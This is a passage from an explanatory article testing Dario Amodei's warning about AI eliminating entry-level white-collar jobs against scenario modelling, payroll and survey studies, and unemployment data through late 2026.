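| Labor share of income (60% now) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
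| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario produces unemployment in Amodei's range, and only near the bottom of it. That scenario requires the share of work involving AI to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years, with almost no human involvement in that work and no new tasks for people. The economy would also be growing more than three times as fast as in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. In the model, rapid growth and high unemployment can occur together, as Amodei suggests, but unemployment does not reach 20% even with 15% growth.

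Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. They find that almost all the divergence comes after 2027, because the scenarios start from the same mid-2026 estimates, so low unemployment in 2026 is consistent with all three, including the extreme one.

The unemployment figures also depend heavily on how fast wages adjust. In reruns of the extreme scenario, unemployment reached 15.2% with very rigid wages but only 3.1% with fully flexible ones. In the flexible case, however, cognitive workers earned 42% less than they would have without AI. Amodei's unemployment forecast could therefore be wrong even if AI greatly reduced these workers' incomes.

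The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the paper in August 2026 to find out which scenario matched the public's expectations. Respondents said which of eight tasks AI would do as well as a skilled professional by 2030, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find a new occupation. The typical respondent expected AI to match a skilled professional at six of the eight tasks, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do. They thought a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation.

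Running the model separately on the answers of each of the 3,259 people who had answered all five questions gave a median output 8.6% above the path without AI and a median unemployment rate of 4.6%. These results are very close to the substantial scenario, partly because the runs used that scenario's values for everything the survey had not asked about, including wage rigidity and the creation of new tasks. About 10% of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public summary of the model. The survey shows what Americans expect from AI but adds little evidence about its future effects.

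### What the model leaves out

Amodei is concerned that beginners will do much worse than everyone else. The model cannot test this claim about entry-level jobs because it has no category for age or seniority. Workers in the same group are identical except that some have jobs and others do not. New entrants to the labor force join the two groups and the unemployed in proportion to their size, so even in the extreme scenario, new graduates start out with the same unemployment rate as the rest of the labor force.

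The scenarios can still be roughly compared with Amodei's forecast. The cognitive group has about 102 million jobs, of which the substantial scenario eliminates about 4 million and the extreme one about 22 million. If every job lost in the substantial scenario were entry-level, about 16% of ITIF's 25.6 million entry-level jobs would disappear, well short of half. Losing half, with no change in senior jobs, would put total cognitive losses at about 12.8 million, between the two scenarios. Unemployment could then stay below 10% even if Amodei were right about entry-level jobs. However, the scenarios give net losses. If firms hired more senior staff while cutting junior posts, as in the earlier law firm example, entry-level jobs could fall by much more than the net figure.

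Some of the other omissions make the model too optimistic about unemployment. It leaves out the drop in spending when people lose their jobs, which can put others out of work. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could eliminate the physical jobs that many displaced office workers are supposed to move into. The model also understates the income individuals lose, because it assumes that anyone who moves to the other group immediately earns its full wage, while a former analyst would probably start near the bottom.

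Other omissions have the opposite effect, making the model's predicted unemployment rate too high. The model leaves out government measures to protect jobs and the extra demand from building data centers, which supports employment while the boom lasts. It also assumes that every displaced worker enters unemployment, but in practice many people stop looking for work and so aren't counted as unemployed. In November 2026 the number of US jobs fell by 6,000, yet the unemployment rate dropped to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). If displaced office workers also stop looking, the official rate will be lower than the model predicts, even though just as many people are out of work.

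In the model, AI's effect on research adds less than 1% to labor productivity by 2030, partly because research still depends on physical work. More than one reviewer thought this estimate was too low. Faster research would raise output, but it could also lead sooner to AI systems that displace workers. Some reviewers regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

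## What employment data show so far

US unemployment has fallen since 60 Minutes broadcast the interview. The government's first estimate for November 2025 was 4.6%, according to Calculated Risk's *November Employment Report* (2025), and the rate was 4.0% a year later. The decline is not entirely a good sign, because part of it came from the labor force shrinking by 1 million over the year, as Rainey reported. But white-collar employers have not cut staff overall. Professional and business services, which includes law, accounting and consulting firms, added 269,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

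These totals do not separate beginners from everyone else. The best-known attempt to do so uses payroll records.

### The Stanford payroll study

ADP runs payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much a language model could speed up their tasks, then compared employment in the two most exposed groups with that in the other three.

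From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 until June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the more exposed occupations now have 89. They would have 110 if they had kept pace with the less exposed ones. That shortfall of 21 out of 110 is the study's headline figure, a relative employment gap of 19%.

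The study found no economy-wide displacement. Total employment at these firms rose about 6%, and about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose about 10%. Huang's claim that more productive companies hire more people fits the figures for experienced workers but not those for beginners.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer newcomers. Layoffs cannot explain it, because young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022. The employment losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, and there is no similar pattern where they mostly work alongside it.

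Base pay has hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and shares. By contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found slower real wage growth in highly exposed occupations but no detectable effect on employment. However, they compared whole occupations, which can hide a fall in employment among the youngest workers.

Earlier versions of the Stanford study had lower headline figures. The first, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline. On 13 November 2025, three days before the broadcast, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised it to 16%. These two figures are not directly comparable with the current 19%, because they come from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes in overall hiring at each firm. By the current measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and widened by four points, to 19%, over the next 11 months.

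The older result also became weaker after the researchers improved how they match jobs to occupations. Under the August 2025 sample rules, the estimated decline within firms for the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from about 11% to about 5% and is no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth remains 10 to 12%.

### How much of the gap is due to AI

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much AI contributed. They tested several other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

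| Adjustment | Difference in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points (weakly significant) |
| All three | −8 points (not significant) |

Higher interest rates could also explain the employment gap, since they discourage hiring and began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates does not change the result, but the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

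Another possible explanation is the slump in technology hiring after the pandemic boom. The results are similar when the researchers leave out computer occupations or technology firms, so the slump explains at most a small part of them.

The timing is a harder objection to answer. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and had been losing ground since mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 these occupations had only returned to their relative position of 2018 and 2019. The decline then continued for another three and a half years, which rules out a simple return to normal after a boom, but not some other lasting change that began around 2020. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the payroll figures every month, also notes that with the fullest set of controls the declines become statistically significant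 only in 2024. It attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI.

Remote work is one such lasting change. According to a New York Fed study reported by CBS News, it caused most of the rise in unemployment among young graduates, because managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance. In the ADP data, remote work explains little of the gap. But Lambert and Schindler, two economists who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link with AI exposure largely disappears once they account for remote work. When the Stanford team applied the same method to ADP records, the link remained, so the disagreement seems to come from differences in the data.

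Adjusting for education halves the gap. The adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because generative AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. Or it may remove a separate cause, if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. The data cannot settle this, because the occupations exposed to AI are also the ones that employ most graduates.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points to weak hiring in every industry, which hurts anyone trying to get a first job. Weak hiring could affect occupations exposed to AI more if they depend more on new graduates. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in occupations where few workers have degrees.

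ADP's clients also tend to be large, and the sample contains more exposed occupations than the economy as a whole. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. But in professional, information and financial services, the industries Amodei was talking about, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. AI probably caused some of the youth gap there, but 19% is too high an estimate of its effect on young workers in the whole economy.

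### Anthropic's study of unemployment

Anthropic published its own study in March 2026, using the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. To measure each occupation's exposure to AI, the study counts a task only if a language model could in theory help someone do it at least twice as fast and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude does alone count fully, and tasks where it helps a person count half. An occupation's exposure is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

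For example, suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week on tasks Claude automates, 20% on tasks Claude helps with, and the rest on tasks it isn't used for. The clerk's occupation scores 50%. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero. Actual use is far behind what is possible. AI could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but by this measure only 33% are covered.

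The study compares the most exposed quarter of workers with those who score zero, using a method called difference-in-differences. It subtracts the change in unemployment in one group from the change in the other, so that anything affecting both equally, such as a recession, cancels out. For example, figures from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, show that unemployment since 2022 rose by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. The difference is −0.08 points, which gives no sign that AI raised unemployment. The method assumes that without AI, unemployment would have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is doubtful for office workers and cooks in the years around a pandemic.

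Anthropic found a slight increase in unemployment among workers exposed to AI relative to other workers, but it was too small to distinguish from zero. The survey data could only show an increase of about one percentage point or more. The exposed workers make up a quarter of the workforce, so one percentage point is roughly 400,000 people. The study therefore rules out mass layoffs but could miss smaller job losses.

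It also measured how often people aged 22 to 25 start new jobs. About 2% of them enter an unexposed occupation each month, a rate that has stayed steady. Entry into the most exposed occupations has fallen since 2024, and its average since ChatGPT's release is 14% below the 2022 level. Workers over 25 show no such fall. The result is only just statistically significant, and people often misreport job changes in surveys. Still, it is consistent with the payroll study, which uses a different data source.

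### McCrory against Amodei

Anthropic's Peter McCrory updated this work in an essay on X in July 2026. He still found no relative increase in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate. He did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). Lichtenberg described the essay as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings.

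One of McCrory's reasons is that there is no occupation in the government's database for which Claude handles every task. That is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace whole occupations, but a firm can employ fewer juniors long before AI does everything they do, as the law firm example showed. He also argued that AI rewards expertise. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) quotes him as saying that people who know their field succeed more often with Claude and recover better from its mistakes. Like Autor's argument about expertise, this is better news for experienced staff than for beginners. McCrory said it was hard to tell how much of the weaker hiring of young people was due to AI and how much to remote work, tighter credit and the slowdown after the pandemic.

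The two predictions do not strictly conflict, because McCrory's runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030. The three scenarios for 2030 also diverge mostly after 2027. But for both predictions to be right, nearly all the damage would have to happen in the last three years of Amodei's period. The one-year mark of his "one to five years" has already passed, and unemployment stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October 2026.

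### Yale's tracker and a Danish study

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the mix of jobs across the economy. If AI were displacing workers on a large scale, the share of people in highly exposed occupations should shrink, and those occupations should account for more of the unemployed. Its researchers wrote for Brookings that neither had happened by October 2025. An update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The Yale figures are good evidence against economy-wide disruption, but a change confined to workers in their early twenties would barely affect them.

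*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Its data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use.

### Why unemployment can stay flat while the gap widens

The affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the ADP sample in November 2022, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations, which is about 4% of all workers. A shortfall of 21 for every 100 workers in this 4% comes to 0.9% of the workforce. Even if all of these missing workers were unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be less than one percentage point higher, and changes elsewhere in the economy could easily hide that.

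Irwin and Brown (2026) suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment. Most people who would otherwise have been hired are probably not counted as unemployed, because they took other work, returned to study or stopped looking. In October 2026, 6 million Americans wanted a job but did not count as unemployed, mostly because they had not searched in the previous four weeks.

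Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 with their unemployment in earlier summers, and with that of older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant relative increase, even after adding graduates who wanted work but weren't looking for it, whom the unemployment rate excludes.

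The New York Fed's data show a similar pattern for graduates aged 22 to 27. Their unemployment rate was about 5.7% at the end of 2025, and *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 5.2% in the Fed's latest update. However, 42.5% of those with jobs were in work that does not usually require a degree, the same share as in late 2025, when it was the highest since 2020.

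AI seems more likely to push new graduates into worse jobs than to leave them without work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment among the new graduates most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. The paper measures exposure by what people studied, so it can detect losses that don't show up in an average of all graduates.

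### How far the gap is from half

The payroll gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, about 0.36 points a month. At that pace, it would reach about 36% in May 2030, when Amodei's forecast period ends. It would not reach 50%, the loss he warned of, until mid-2033. Because the published figures are rounded, the projection for May 2030 could be from about 31% to 41%.

This illustrates scale and is not a forecast. The gap is relative to less exposed occupations, so it is larger than the loss of jobs when those occupations are growing. If they employed 20% more young people by then than in 2022, a 36% gap would mean that exposed occupations had lost about 23% of their young workers since 2022. The gap can also widen without any job losses if employment in less exposed occupations grows faster.

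In the year before the October 2026 update of the payroll data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 5.4% among women and 3.1% among men. At those rates, employment would fall by 24% among women and 15% among men over five years. For half the jobs to disappear in five years, as Amodei warned could happen, employment would have to fall by about 13% a year, more than twice the rate among women.

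The payroll gap also doesn't cover exactly the group Amodei warned about. It leaves out entry-level workers over 25 and includes customer service staff, whom most people may not picture as white-collar beginners. The gap includes any effects of remote work and education, so AI's share could be well below the total.

The gap could level off if firms find they need juniors to replace retiring staff, or if hiring recovers generally. It could also widen much faster as AI improves. By Anthropic's measure, people still use AI for only about a third of computer and mathematical work, so employers could automate far more of it even without better models.
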